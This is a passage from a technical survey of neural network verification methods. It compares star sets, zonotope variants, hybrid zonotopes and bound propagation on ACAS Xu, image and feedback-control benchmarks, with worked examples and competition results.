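Together, the single-threaded changes after depth-first search made verification of property 3 about 11 times faster. Zonotope bounds and contraction contributed a factor of about 2. The remaining factor of more than 5 came from computing bounds directly, storing a known point and processing a whole layer at once. Processing a whole layer at once saves work because a neuron that is stable on a piece is also stable on every part of it, so the program doesn't need to retest it after a cut.

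The speedup factors depend partly on the order in which the changes were made. Known points and zonotopes avoid some of the same LPs, so whichever is added second looks less useful. With zonotopes but no known points, property 3 took about 670 seconds, which is 2.4 times faster than with neither.

Depth-first search helped almost exclusively when the network was unsafe. In all 34 additional problems it solved, the network violated property 2, and the search could report the violation as soon as one piece reached the unsafe region. On network 2-2, it found a violation in 0.7 seconds, while breadth-first search timed out.

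In the parallel version, each thread keeps its own list of pieces and passes some on when another thread runs out. Bak and colleagues tested this on property 2 for network 4-2, which has 484,555 pieces. The search took 655 seconds with one thread on the laptop and about 15 seconds on a server with 48 cores.

### Comparison with other tools

Bak and colleagues also compared the parallel version with other tools on the remaining ACAS Xu properties, using the same laptop. They analysed the two input boxes of property 6 separately. Neurify is a faster successor to ReluVal.

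| Property | Network | Result | Stars with zonotopes (s) | Neurify (s) | NNV, exact stars (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1-1 | safe | 13 | 12 | 671 |
| 6, first box | 1-1 | safe | 67 | 3 | 6,230 |
| 6, second box | 1-1 | safe | 76 | 1 | 7,612 |
| 7 | 1-9 | unsafe | 5,948 | 804 | no result |
| 8 | 2-9 | unsafe | 0.7 | 64 | no result |
| 9 | 3-3 | safe | 88 | 393 | 12,576 |
| 10 | 4-5 | safe | 12 | 1 | 457 |

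On property 9 the new program was 143 times faster than NNV. Both followed the same 338,600 pieces, so the whole gain came from spending less time on each one. Zonotopes can't account for all of it, because the gain also includes the effects of using 12 threads and switching from MATLAB to Python.

Exact search can be slow even when a property is easy to prove. Neurify was faster on every network for property 1, and on network 1-1 it took 0.1 seconds while the exact search took 10. The property limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500, but on this network the score never reaches 1, so a very rough enclosure is enough to prove the property, yet the exact search still follows every piece. On properties 2 to 4, the exact search was generally faster than Neurify on problems that took more than about two seconds, and Neurify failed to finish seven of the problems for property 2.

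NNV's single-star enclosure proved only 68 of the 180 problems, and the exact search also solved those 68 quickly. The largest difference in time was on property 3 for network 3-3, where the single star took 1.2 seconds and the exact search took 3.1 seconds.

Bak and colleagues classified networks 3-3 and 4-2 as safe for property 2, but these two results deserve some caution. No other tool in their comparison finished either network. Bak and colleagues found violations in the other 34 networks, whereas Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the same 36. Bak and colleagues say their program doesn't account for rounding, because they had no LP solver that was fast and also rounded safely, so a violation very close to the limit could go unnoticed.

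All the published timings are for ACAS Xu, and Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their optimisations to it. They also ran the search on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs, but it worked only when the changes to the image were small enough. For such networks they recommend over-approximation with refinement, because the number of pieces quickly becomes too large.

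### Enclosing first and splitting later

*nnenum* (2021), a paper about the tool of the same name, describes this combination. The tool uses fast over-approximations first and splits on a ReLU only when they fail to prove the property. The search resembles the one with V-zono but needs no vertices. In the tool's documentation, also titled *nnenum*, Bak writes that the over-approximations include three types of zonotope and stars with the triangle relaxation. The documentation doesn't name the three types, but they presumably differ in the slope of the band around each ReLU. For example, a band with slope 0 never includes negative outputs, while DeepZ's band often gives a better upper bound.

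From the cheapest test to the most expensive, the search treats a piece as follows:

1. Enclose all the outputs it can produce with zonotopes. If these miss the unsafe region, discard the piece.
2. Otherwise, enclose the outputs more tightly with a star and test again.
3. If the star also overlaps the unsafe region, cut the piece at an unstable neuron, contract the factors' ranges and repeat the tests on both halves.

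On the full input square of the running example, the DeepZ zonotope gives the output range [−1, 2.5] and the star gives [0, 2.5]. Both include values above 2.45, so the program cuts at z1 = 0.

On the half where z1 ≥ 0, the first neuron is active and x1 lies in the contracted range [−0.5, 1]. The second neuron has bounds −1 and 1.5, which give the band a slope of 0.6 and m = 0.3. With e as the new factor, the output is

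y = z1 + 0.6·z2 + 0.3 + 0.3·e = 1.6·x1 + 0.2·x2 + 0.3 + 0.3·e,

which ranges over [−1, 2.4]. On the other half the first neuron outputs 0, x1 lies in [−1, 0.5], and the zonotope gives [−0.6, 1]. Both ranges stay below 2.45, so the zonotopes prove the property after one cut and neither half needs a star.

A star on the positive half would give [0, 2.4]. Its upper bound matches the zonotope's because both sets reach it at the input (1, 1), which is in the half. The zonotope reaches its lower bound of −1 at the corner (−0.5, −1), which is outside the half. The real network outputs 0 there because both ReLUs output 0. The zonotope treats the first neuron as active, since z1 ≥ 0 throughout the half, and so passes −1 on to the output. The star excludes this corner because it keeps the constraint z1 ≥ 0. V-zono, which starts from the half's own vertices, also excludes it and gives a lower bound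 of −0.6.

The gap doesn't affect the proof here, but in a deeper network the negative lower bound could make the next ReLU look unstable, and such errors build up from layer to layer. The 2021 paper reports that, because of this buildup, the standard approach of refining an over-approximation whenever it fails slows verification down. Computing an enclosure that fails takes time, and the program still has to split the piece afterwards. In his talk, Bak described the choice between splitting and over-approximating as the main challenge in combining them.

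### Finding counterexamples

Once an exact piece reaches the output, a single LP finds a counterexample if the piece contains one. For example, if the limit is lowered to 1.8, maximising y over the piece where both neurons are active gives an input on the right-hand edge of the square, where the output is 2.

The program can find a counterexample before an exact piece reaches the output. According to Bak, nnenum can also run attacks during the search from foolbox, a library of methods for finding adversarial examples. A successful attack ends the search with a counterexample, but a failed one doesn't prove that none exists.

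### Results and later development

In the first neural network verification competition, in 2020, nnenum was the only tool to verify all the ACAS Xu problems, each in less than 10 seconds. The exact search of the same year took up to 408 seconds for properties 1 to 4 on the laptop. The competition had 186 problems, which suggests it also included properties 5 to 10. If so, the time for property 7 fell from 5,948 seconds to under 10. The competition computer may have been faster, and the results don't show how much of the gain came from zonotopes, stars or attacks.

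Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe a later version that converts max pooling into ReLU layers. This allowed the tool to analyse more networks, including VGG image classifiers. The conversion works because the larger of two values p and q is

q + ReLU(p − q).

In the ImageStar example, rewriting max(4 + a, 3) as 3 + ReLU(a + 1) lets an over-approximation use the sloping upper bound of the ReLU triangle, which is tighter than the constant upper bound that ImageStars use.

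The 2022 version still solved its LPs with GLPK on CPUs. It entered four benchmarks: ACAS Xu, one with MNIST networks and two with other image networks.

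## Extending zonotopes with constraints, binary variables and polynomial terms

In the star-set search, the zonotope around each star can't represent cuts, so its bounds become too loose as cuts accumulate. Another approach is to extend the zonotope itself. A constrained zonotope stores cuts as linear equations between its factors. A hybrid zonotope also has factors that can only be −1 or 1, so a single set can hold every piece of an exact analysis. A polynomial zonotope multiplies factors, which produces curved sets.

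### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope has the form

{ c + G·e : every entry of e lies in [−1, 1], and A·e = d }.

An affine map changes only c and G, as with an ordinary zonotope. The factors no longer vary independently, so computing a bound requires solving an LP. Another LP tests for emptiness by minimizing the largest absolute value among the entries of e, subject to A·e = d. The set is empty if this minimum exceeds 1.

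A cut is an inequality, so storing it as an equation takes an extra factor to absorb the slack. Suppose the cut keeps the points with h·x ≤ g, and let q be the lowest value of h·x when the factors vary freely, which is h·c minus the sum of the absolute entries of hG. On the part that remains, h·x lies between q and g. A new factor e′ can represent its position in that range:

(hG)·e + ((g − q)/2)·e′ = (g + q)/2 − h·c.

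In the running example, the cut z1 ≥ 0 means −z1 ≤ 0, so g = 0 and q = −1.5. The equation becomes

e1 + e2/2 = 0.75 + 0.75·e3,

which confines z1 to [0, 1.5]. The cut z2 ≥ 0 adds e1 − e2/2 = 0.75 + 0.75·e4. These four factors and two equations describe the pentagon on which both neurons are active, which no ordinary zonotope can do.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, state the rule only for hyperplanes that intersect the set. This condition is needed because, if every point violates the cut, q is larger than g and the equation can keep a point it should remove.

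### Why they describe the same sets as stars

A constrained zonotope can be written as a star whose predicate variables are the zonotope's factors. Each factor's range becomes two predicate rows, ei ≤ 1 and −ei ≤ 1, and each equality constraint becomes two opposite inequalities.

For the reverse, take a non-empty star whose predicate confines each variable ai to an interval [li, ui]. Substituting

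ai = (li + ui)/2 + ((ui − li)/2)·ei

turns the variables into factors, and a slack factor turns each predicate row into an equation. Every bounded polytope is such a star. Conversely, every such star is an affine image of a bounded polytope and therefore a bounded polytope itself. All three forms describe the same sets.

Constrained zonotopes grow more than star sets when constraints are added. Intersecting with a half-space adds one inequality to a star set, but one equation and one factor to a constrained zonotope. For the triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU, Zhang and Xu add four factors and three equations to the constrained zonotope, while a star set needs one more variable and three more inequalities.

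Equations make it easy to intersect two sets. One combines the equations of both sets and adds equations that make their points equal. Hybrid zonotopes depend on this operation.

Lemesle and colleagues keep the inequalities, so the "constrained zonotopes" in PyRAT are actually star sets. They start with DeepZ's band and add y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z for each unstable neuron, which gives the triangle. To find bounds without an LP solver, PyRAT multiplies each constraint by a non-negative number and subtracts the results from the quantity being bounded. The constraints make the subtracted terms non-negative, so the minimum of the remaining expression is a valid lower bound, and computing it requires only a sum of absolute values.

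In the running example, the DeepZ zonotope gives y a lower bound of −1, and both hidden outputs are constrained to be at least 0. Subtracting half of each hidden output from y leaves y/2, so y ≥ −0.5. Subtracting all of each leaves 0, so y ≥ 0, the same bound as with a star. PyRAT improves the multipliers by gradient ascent and can stop at any time, because every choice of multipliers gives a sound bound.

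### The exact graph of a ReLU

A hybrid zonotope adds a vector b of binary factors:

A hybrid zonotope extends a zonotope with binary variables and linear equality constraints. It is the set { c + G·e + H·b : every entry of e lies in [−1, 1], every entry of b is −1 or 1, and A·e + B·b = d }, where c is the center, the columns of G and H are the generators, e contains the continuous variables, b contains the binary variables, and A, B and d define the constraints.

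Fixing the values of the binary factors gives a constrained zonotope, so a set with n binary factors is a union of up to 2^n constrained zonotopes. The equations may make many of them empty.

The graph of a ReLU between l and u consists of two line segments, and one binary factor can choose between them. Write the pre-activation as z = p − n, where p and n are at least 0 and at most one of them is positive. Then ReLU(z) = p. Two factors s and t set their sizes:

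p = (u/2)·(1 + s) and n = (−l/2)·(1 + t).

Two equations with slack factors s′ and t′ connect them to the binary factor:

s + s′ = b − 1 and t + t′ = −b − 1.

If b = 1, then t + t′ = −2, which is possible only if t and t′ are both −1. So n = 0, while s can still take any value. If b = −1, s and t swap roles, so p = 0. The graph therefore takes four continuous factors, one binary factor and two equations.

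Chung and Kousik (2025) use this version, up to signs and labels, in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*. In *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) get the same counts from a parallelogram that has the graph as two of its edges. The binary factor places a copy of the parallelogram in one of two positions, and in each position the copy overlaps the original in exactly one of the graph's two segments.

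So far the graph covers every z between l and u. To restrict it to the values that occur, one intersects it with the incoming set, which takes one more equation per neuron. In the running example these equations are

- e1 + e2/2 = p1 − n1
- e1 − e2/2 = p2 − n2

and the output is y = p1 + p2. The whole network becomes one set with 10 continuous factors, 2 binary factors and 6 equations. Its four combinations of binary values are the four stars of the exact analysis. The single set therefore has y in exactly [0, 2], which proves that y stays below 2.45.

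### Where the exponential work goes

Each unstable neuron adds four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations. An ACAS Xu network with every neuron unstable would need 1,205 continuous factors, 300 binary factors and roughly 900 equations, while a list of its pieces could in principle have 2^300 entries.

But a hybrid zonotope doesn't show which of its pieces are empty or how far they extend. To bound an output or test for overlap with the unsafe region, one has to solve a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which can take exponential time. Ortiz and colleagues contrast the linear growth of their sets with the exponential growth of star sets. The comparison is fair for storage, but a list of stars is the result of a search that the MILP solver still has to do for a hybrid zonotope.

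A MILP solver typically starts by letting the binary factors take any value between −1 and 1. The two equations of the ReLU graph then only require

p/u + n/(−l) ≤ 1.

Substituting n = p − z gives p ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the ReLU triangle. The solver therefore starts from the single star, which has an upper bound of 2.5 in the running example.

Next, the solver fixes a binary factor. With b1 = −1, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 1.25. With b1 = 1, the upper bound is still 2.5, because the triangle of the other neuron still has the bounds −1.5 and 1.5. Fixing b2 as well lowers the maximum to 2 or less. Proving the property this way takes five LPs. V-zono needed only one cut, because it recomputed the second neuron's bounds on each half. (Commercial solvers also tighten bounds during the search, so they might do better than this.)

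According to Lemesle and colleagues, who also implemented hybrid zonotopes in PyRAT, these MILPs are hard to solve, which limits the method to small networks for now.

### Three small networks

Ortiz and colleagues represented networks with up to 40 hidden neurons. One network approximates the function cos(x1) + sin(x2), and another is a controller that steers an object with a given position and speed to a target. They also followed the controller over five time steps, using a copy of the network for each step.

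| Network | Binary factors | Possible combinations | Non-empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of two inputs | 40 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | 829 |
| Controller, one step | 12 | 4,096 | 32 |
| Controller, five steps | 60 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 8 |

The 829 pieces are close to N²/2 = 800, which is about where Hanin and Rolnick's counts in two-dimensional slices started. The five-step analysis has so few pieces because it starts from a small square of initial states. The analysis showed that the object reaches the target region from every point in that square.

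The last network Ortiz and colleagues tested distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, using 784 inputs and 10 hidden neurons. It classified 99.5% of 2,163 test images correctly. For each digit, they started from the average image and let every pixel vary by a fraction of its standard deviation. A fraction of about 0.3 was enough for the exact output range to include misclassifications. Computing this range was feasible despite the number of inputs because the ten binary factors have at most 1,024 combinations.

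Ortiz and colleagues ran all these examples on one core of a laptop but give no running times, so the examples show that the representation works without showing how fast it is.

A program can build the graph of the whole network once, over a large box of inputs, and intersect it with any smaller input set later. But a larger box leaves more neurons unstable, so the reusable set has more binary factors than a set built for one question.

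Controlling a nonlinear system also requires a set that represents the system itself. In *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) break the system's equations into steps with one or two variables and approximate each step by flat pieces. For example, 21 points on the sine curve between −4 and 4 give 20 line segments, and binary factors choose among them. Allowing for the approximation error makes the result an over-approximation. The equations of an inverted pendulum take five such steps, only one of which multiplies two variables. Breaking up the equations keeps the number of pieces manageable, since a grid over all the variables at once would grow exponentially with the number of variables.

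### Training a network until it is safe

Chung and Kousik use hybrid zonotopes to change a network that fails verification. They intersect the network's output set with the unsafe region and train the network until a MILP shows that the intersection is empty. Both the input set and the unsafe region can be unions of polytopes.

A yes-or-no test can't guide training, so Chung and Kousik turn it into a measurement. They let the input factors range over [−r, r] instead of [−1, 1] and look for the smallest r at which an unsafe output occurs. The network is safe exactly when this value is above 1. In the running example the largest output is 2r. A limit of 2.45 therefore gives r = 1.225, which is safe, and a limit of 1.8 gives r = 0.9, which is unsafe. (The ReLU graphs have to cover the enlarged input set as well.)

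Training should increase r, but a small change in the weights may leave the solution of a MILP unchanged, so the solution's gradient is often zero or undefined. Chung and Kousik therefore let the binary factors vary continuously and take the gradient from the resulting LP. They add a term to this LP to keep the gradient informative.

Without that term, the relaxed value of r never exceeds the true value and can be far below it. In the running example, with the limit 2.45 and graphs that cover pre-activations from −2 to 2, the relaxed value is only 0.45, although the network is already safe. The method therefore checks the network with the exact MILP every five iterations and stops as soon as the intersection is empty.

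They tested the method on networks with two inputs and two outputs:

| Hidden neurons | Iterations | Total time (s) | One MILP test (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| 60 | 20 | 2.8 | 0.026 |
| 120 | 10 | 11.0 | 0.10 |
| 240 | 5 | 47.9 | 0.32 |
| 240, in three layers of 80 | 5 | 48.7 | 1.40 |

Their earlier method based on constrained zonotopes took 3.7 seconds with 10 neurons and 1,598 seconds with 20, and it timed out with 30.

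With 240 neurons in one layer, computing the gradient took 97.9% of the training time, so the MILP was not the bottleneck. This surprised Chung and Kousik, who suggest that the solver's optimisations may explain the MILP's speed. Having only two inputs probably helps too, since 240 lines divide a plane into at most 28,921 regions, a tiny fraction of the 2^240 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Networks with more inputs could be much harder. Each result comes from a single run.

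They also trained a controller with three hidden neurons to keep a simple system inside an L-shaped or similarly non-convex region forever. To prove that it does, it is enough to show that every point in the region is still in the region after one step. Training took 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds. It failed to converge when the learning rate was too high or when they used a simpler optimiser.

In another test, they trained a policy for a car that parks by drifting sideways between obstacles. Training took 13.7 seconds, but it used a neural network model of the car, whose error they estimated from samples. The guarantee therefore holds for the real car only if no unsampled error is larger than the estimate.

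### Running a recurrent network forwards and backwards

Restricting the inputs in a set of input-output pairs gives the outputs reachable from those inputs, and restricting the outputs gives the inputs that lead to them. In the running example, adding the condition y ≥ 1.8 leaves only the combination b1 = b2 = 1 and the inputs with x1 ≥ 0.9, which form the same unsafe strip as before.

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply hybrid zonotopes to recurrent networks, which carry some of their hidden values over to the next time step. One recurrent network models a physical system and another controls it, with each receiving the other's output. For every time step, the method builds a hybrid zonotope whose points pair the initial state with the current one.

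A hidden layer depends on both the layer before it and its own values from the previous step. If the analysis stored these in separate sets, it could combine values from different initial states. The method instead gives them shared factors and equations, so they always belong to the same run.

Zhang and Xu avoid unrolling the network into one large feed-forward network with a copy for each time step. The number of binary factors still grows with time because each step can add unstable neurons.

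The method was tested on a model of two carts with springs and dampers, using recurrent networks with 4 and 8 hidden units. The total number of unstable neurons was 3 for the state at step 2, then 5, 6 and 9 for steps 3 to 5. The method computed the exact reachable sets up to step 5 and, going backwards, all the initial states that lead to a given unsafe region at that step. The paper gives no running times. The results apply to the network that imitates the carts, and the real carts may behave differently.

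Zhang and Xu also compute a set of unsafe sequences by combining the reachable sets of the individual steps. Combining the sets independently loses the dependence between steps, so the result can include sequences that no run produces. Their formal definition excludes these sequences because it follows each initial state through the network.

### Choosing how many neurons to treat exactly

Keeping binary factors for only some of the neurons makes the amount of computation adjustable. For the other neurons, the factor varies continuously, which replaces the exact graph with the triangle. Zhang and Xu let the user limit the number of binary factors. They rank the unstable neurons of all layers and time steps by the area of their triangles, −l·u/2, and treat those with the largest areas exactly.

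Zhang and Xu need bounds for every neuron to compute the areas. Exact bounds would require solving two MILPs per neuron, so they use CROWN, a faster method that propagates linear bounds. If CROWN's bounds are too wide, some stable neurons receive unnecessary binary factors, but a neuron that keeps its binary factor is still represented exactly.

With a limit of 0, the result is a single constrained zonotope. Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and the set is exact once the limit reaches the number of unstable neurons. In the cart example, a limit of 9 gave the exact sets and a limit of 2 gave visibly larger ones.

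A partial limit doesn't always help with a particular property. In the running example, both triangles have an area of 1.125. A limit of 2 gives the output range [0, 2], but a limit of 1 gives [0, 2.5], the same as a limit of 0. The area measures the error at one neuron, not how much that error affects the output.

### Polynomial zonotopes

In a polynomial zonotope, a generator can be multiplied by a product of factors, such as e1² or e1·e2, instead of a single factor. The points (e1, e1²), for example, form an arc of a parabola, which no finite union of polytopes can represent exactly.

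This allows a closer fit around an activation function. For a pre-activation between −1.5 and 1.5, ReLU(z) lies between the parabolas

z/2 + z²/3 and z/2 + z²/3 + 0.1875.

The vertical gap between them is a quarter of the gap between DeepZ's parallel lines. Applying this to both neurons of the running example and adding the results gives

y = 0.1875 + e1 + (2/3)·e1² + (1/6)·e2² + 0.09375·e3 + 0.09375·e4.

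No term can exceed its coefficient, so y is at most 2.21. This bound proves the property without a cut or a solver, whereas the zonotope and the single star both gave an upper bound of 2.5. Bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of −1, and accounting for the dependence between e1 and e1² raises it to −0.375.

Curved sets reduce error more for smooth activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, than for ReLU. For smooth functions, halving a short pre-activation interval cuts the error of the best straight band to about a quarter and that of the best parabolic band to about an eighth. For ReLU, both errors only halve, because the kink at 0 stays equally sharp.

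Polynomial zonotopes also suit control loops whose physical system is nonlinear. For example, the pendulum equations multiply the speed by the cosine of the angle, and a polynomial zonotope can store a product of factors as a single term. The result keeps its dependence on the factors of the initial state, which later steps can use.

The main difficulty is the number of terms. Squaring an expression with 305 terms can produce 46,665 different products, and the next layer may square the result again. A program has to merge small terms into a box, which loses some of the dependence they recorded. Finding the exact range of a polynomial with many factors is also hard, so the program usually computes an enclosure instead. PyRAT supports polynomial zonotopes alongside the other types.

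### The older hybrid zonotope

In some papers from 2018 to 2021, "hybrid zonotope" means an ordinary zonotope plus a box. These sets have no binary factors and can't represent a union of separate pieces. The box stores errors that each affect only one coordinate. In the running example, DeepZ's generators (0.375, 0) and (0, 0.375) would become a box with half-width 0.375 in both coordinates, which takes two numbers instead of two columns.

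Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, still use the term in this older sense. They introduce the CH-zonotope, which also combines a zonotope with a box but keeps the number of generators constant. They designed it for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the values reach a fixpoint, meaning they stop changing.

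To analyse such a network, one passes a set through the layer repeatedly until the new set lies inside the previous one. Müller and colleagues prove that, for networks guaranteed to converge to a unique fixpoint, the set then contains the fixpoints of all the inputs. The usual method for loops also keeps the values from earlier iterations. In a small example with two inputs, keeping these values made the output range too wide to prove the classification, while their method proved it.

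The method must repeatedly test whether one set contains another. For ordinary zonotopes in p dimensions, an exact test is intractable in general, and even approximate tests take on the order of p⁶ steps. The test for CH-zonotopes takes on the order of p³ steps, which for p = 100 is about a million instead of a trillion.

Checking whether a zonotope contains another set takes less computation when the zonotope has exactly p generators and its generator matrix is invertible. Multiplying both sets by the inverse turns the zonotope into a cube, and a few sums of absolute values are then enough to check whether the other set fits inside. Limiting the number of generators makes the set slightly larger, but Müller and colleagues report that their tool was about 100 times faster than earlier verifiers for these networks, handled networks about 10 times larger and certified 25% higher accuracy.

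## Choosing a representation and checking the answer

Hybrid zonotopes defer most of the computation to one mixed-integer linear program (MILP) at the end, while star sets spread it over many linear programs (LPs) during the analysis. All the representations involve similar trade-offs.

To compare the representations, assume every layer has w neurons, so multiplying a vector by a weight matrix takes w² multiplications. Depending on its representation, a set is described by v vertices, f facets, r inequalities or equations, or g generators, basis vectors, factors or terms, or by a combination of these. L(g, r) is the time to solve an LP with g variables and r rows. M is the time to solve a MILP with b binary variables, and this time can double with each binary variable.

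| Representation | Affine map | Bounds of one neuron | Half-space cut | Emptiness test | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | rw² + w³ if W has an inverse, otherwise elimination | 2·L(w, r) | 1 new row | L(w, r) | 1 row per cut, up to r²/4 rows per eliminated variable |
| Vertices | vw² | v | up to v²/4 pairs, with an LP for each | immediate | up to v²/4 points per cut |
| Vertices with incidence matrix | vw² | v | up to fv²/4 | immediate | 2^d vertices for a box with d inputs, then 1 per crossed edge |
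| V-zono | (v + g)w² | v + g | not exact | never empty | 1 vector per relaxed neuron |
| Zonotope | (g + 1)w² | g | not exact | never empty | 1 generator per relaxed neuron |
| Star set | (g + 1)w² | 2·L(g, r) | g | L(g, r) | 1 row per cut, or 1 variable and 3 rows per relaxed neuron |
| Constrained zonotope | (g + 1)w² | 2·L(g, r) | g | L(g, r) | 1 factor and 1 equation per cut, or 4 factors and 3 equations per relaxed neuron |
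| Hybrid zonotope | (g + b + 1)w² | 2·M | g + b | M | 4 factors, 1 binary factor and 3 equations per unstable neuron |
| Polynomial zonotope | (g + 1)w² | g for an enclosure | not exact | never empty | up to about g²/2 terms when a layer squares them |

"Not exact" means the result is generally not a set of the same type, so a program has to enclose it in a larger set that is.

In an ACAS Xu layer, w is 50. The affine map takes 15,000 multiplications for a star with 5 basis vectors, 80,000 for 32 vertices and 765,000 for a zonotope with 305 generators. A modern processor needs about a millisecond or less for any of these. Bounding all 50 neurons of the star can take 100 LPs, which need a tenth of a second even at a millisecond each. For small networks, the time spent computing bounds therefore matters much more than the time spent applying the map, unless a half-space method has to eliminate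 variables to apply it.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The most successful verification tools don't store a set for each layer. They use bound propagation, which starts from the output and replaces each ReLU by a linear bound until only the inputs are left. In the running example, ReLU(z) lies below the line z/2 + 0.75 for z between −1.5 and 1.5, so

y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.5 = x1 + 1.5 ≤ 2.5.

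ReLU(z) ≥ α·z is a valid lower bound for every α between 0 and 1. The tool α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent. Setting both slopes to 0 gives y ≥ 0.

The bound of 2.5 doesn't prove that y stays below 2.45, so the program branches. It treats z1 ≥ 0 and z1 ≤ 0 as separate cases and bounds each of them. Where z1 ≥ 0, subtracting β·z1 from z2 can only lower it, for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1 this gives

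z2 ≥ z2 − z1 = −x2 ≥ −1,

which improves on −1.5 without an LP. The upper line for the second ReLU becomes 0.6·z2 + 0.6, and

y ≤ z1 + 0.6·z2 + 0.6 = 1.6·x1 + 0.2·x2 + 0.6 ≤ 2.4.

Where z1 ≤ 0, the same method gives z2 ≤ −x2 ≤ 1, so y is at most 1. Both cases are safe, which proves the property. In a larger network, the program discards the cases it has proved and splits the others again. These steps are mostly matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process many cases at once. However, the program returns a proof or a counterexample, not the reachable set.

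The methods give these results on the running example:

| Method | Range of y before any cut | Proof that y < 2.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 3] | with four strips |
| Zonotope | [−1, 2.5] | after one cut |
| V-zono | [−1, 2.5] | after one cut |
| Single star, or constrained zonotope with relaxed ReLUs | [0, 2.5] | after one cut |
| Bound propagation | [0, 2.5] | after one cut |
| Polynomial zonotope | [−0.375, 2.21] | without a cut |
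| Hybrid zonotope | [0, 2] | one set with two binary factors |
| Exact analysis with half-spaces, vertices, stars or an incidence matrix | [0, 2] | four pieces |

With two neurons, the example shows how tight each enclosure is but not how fast the methods run.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide whether a yes or no is enough. If so, search for a counterexample first and then try bound propagation with branch and bound. Finding every unsafe input takes exact analysis. If a somewhat larger output set is acceptable, a single star or a zonotope will do.
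2. Count the inputs that vary, not the inputs the network has. Vertex methods suit up to about ten. With 20, a single piece in a 50-neuron layer has over a million vertices and takes about 420 MB at 8 bytes per number. Stars and zonotopes have no such limit.
3. Count the unstable neurons with one zonotope pass, which never misses one. With 20 of them there are at most 1,048,576 pieces, or about 17 minutes of work at 1,000 pieces per second. With more, run the exact analysis on a small part of the input box and scale the number of pieces up by volume.
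4. Check the activation functions. Exact splitting works for ReLU, leaky ReLU and hard tanh. Sigmoid and tanh need an enclosure, such as a zonotope, a polynomial zonotope or linear bounds.
5. Estimate the memory. An ACAS Xu output star can hold about 1,900 numbers, or 15 KB. Storing the 484,555 pieces that Bak and colleagues counted for one property could therefore take about 7 GB. A depth-first search avoids this if it only keeps the unsafe pieces.

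Scaling by volume is crude, but it would have overestimated the number of sets by only a factor of about two in Yang and colleagues' one-pixel test on CIFAR-10.

The number of unstable neurons can affect how hard a network is to verify, even when the function it computes stays the same. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same outputs. Its developers use it to turn old verification problems into harder ones.

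### A controller with five inputs

Suppose an engineer has a ReLU controller like those of ACAS Xu and needs to find every input that leads to an unsafe output. This requires exact analysis, because a yes-or-no tool would return only one counterexample. The facet-vertex incidence matrix suits this problem because the input box has only 32 vertices. A depth-first search can use V-zono to discard safe pieces and store the unsafe inputs from the remaining pieces as polytopes.

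With many more inputs, exact stars with zonotope bounds are the better option. If the search takes too long, one can divide the input box into smaller boxes and analyse each separately. Even an unfinished run then gives complete answers for some boxes and shows where the undecided inputs are.

### An image with 784 pixels

When all 784 pixels can change in a robustness query, listing the vertices and halving the range of every input are both infeasible. The answer only has to be yes or no, so the best plan is to attack the network, bound its scores, and split neurons if the bounds are too loose.

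The developers of CORA, a zonotope tool, proposed a set of 180 VNN-COMP queries for networks with 7 layers of 250 neurons. The input images have 784 or 3,072 values, and the time limit averages 30 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, α,β-CROWN found 127 counterexamples and 25 proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, found 126 counterexamples and 21 proofs. So an attack settled most of the queries, and splitting probably accounts for only a few proofs.

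The star-based tool nnenum also proved 21 properties but found only one counterexample. Its low total on these problems therefore reflects its search for counterexamples more than its sets.

### A controller in a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, the analysis has to return a set at every step, because the next step starts from it. Stars work well if the physical system is linear. For nonlinear systems, the usual choices are polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models, which store a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error.

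The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition on physical systems controlled by neural networks, with 12 benchmarks and no ranking. None of the four tools that took part is based on star sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach encloses the network with zonotopes and the physical system with Taylor models. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with bound propagation, and immrax combines bound propagation with intervals or half-space polytopes.

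CORA proved 14 of its 23 problems, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. Its results also show what makes a loop hard to analyse:

- For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds with an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained on sets of states. If retraining is possible, it may help more than a better representation.
- For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial range of each of the four state variables to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Covering the rest would take many more runs.
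- For a docking spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable but the computed set grew until it was useless. The equations of motion are linear, so the growth probably came from enclosing the controller, which has 512 tanh neurons.

### Where set-based tools stand

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. In both years the best tools used bound propagation and branch-and-bound on GPUs.

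On each benchmark in 2026, the best tool received 100 points and the others a proportional share. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, stars and MILPs. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

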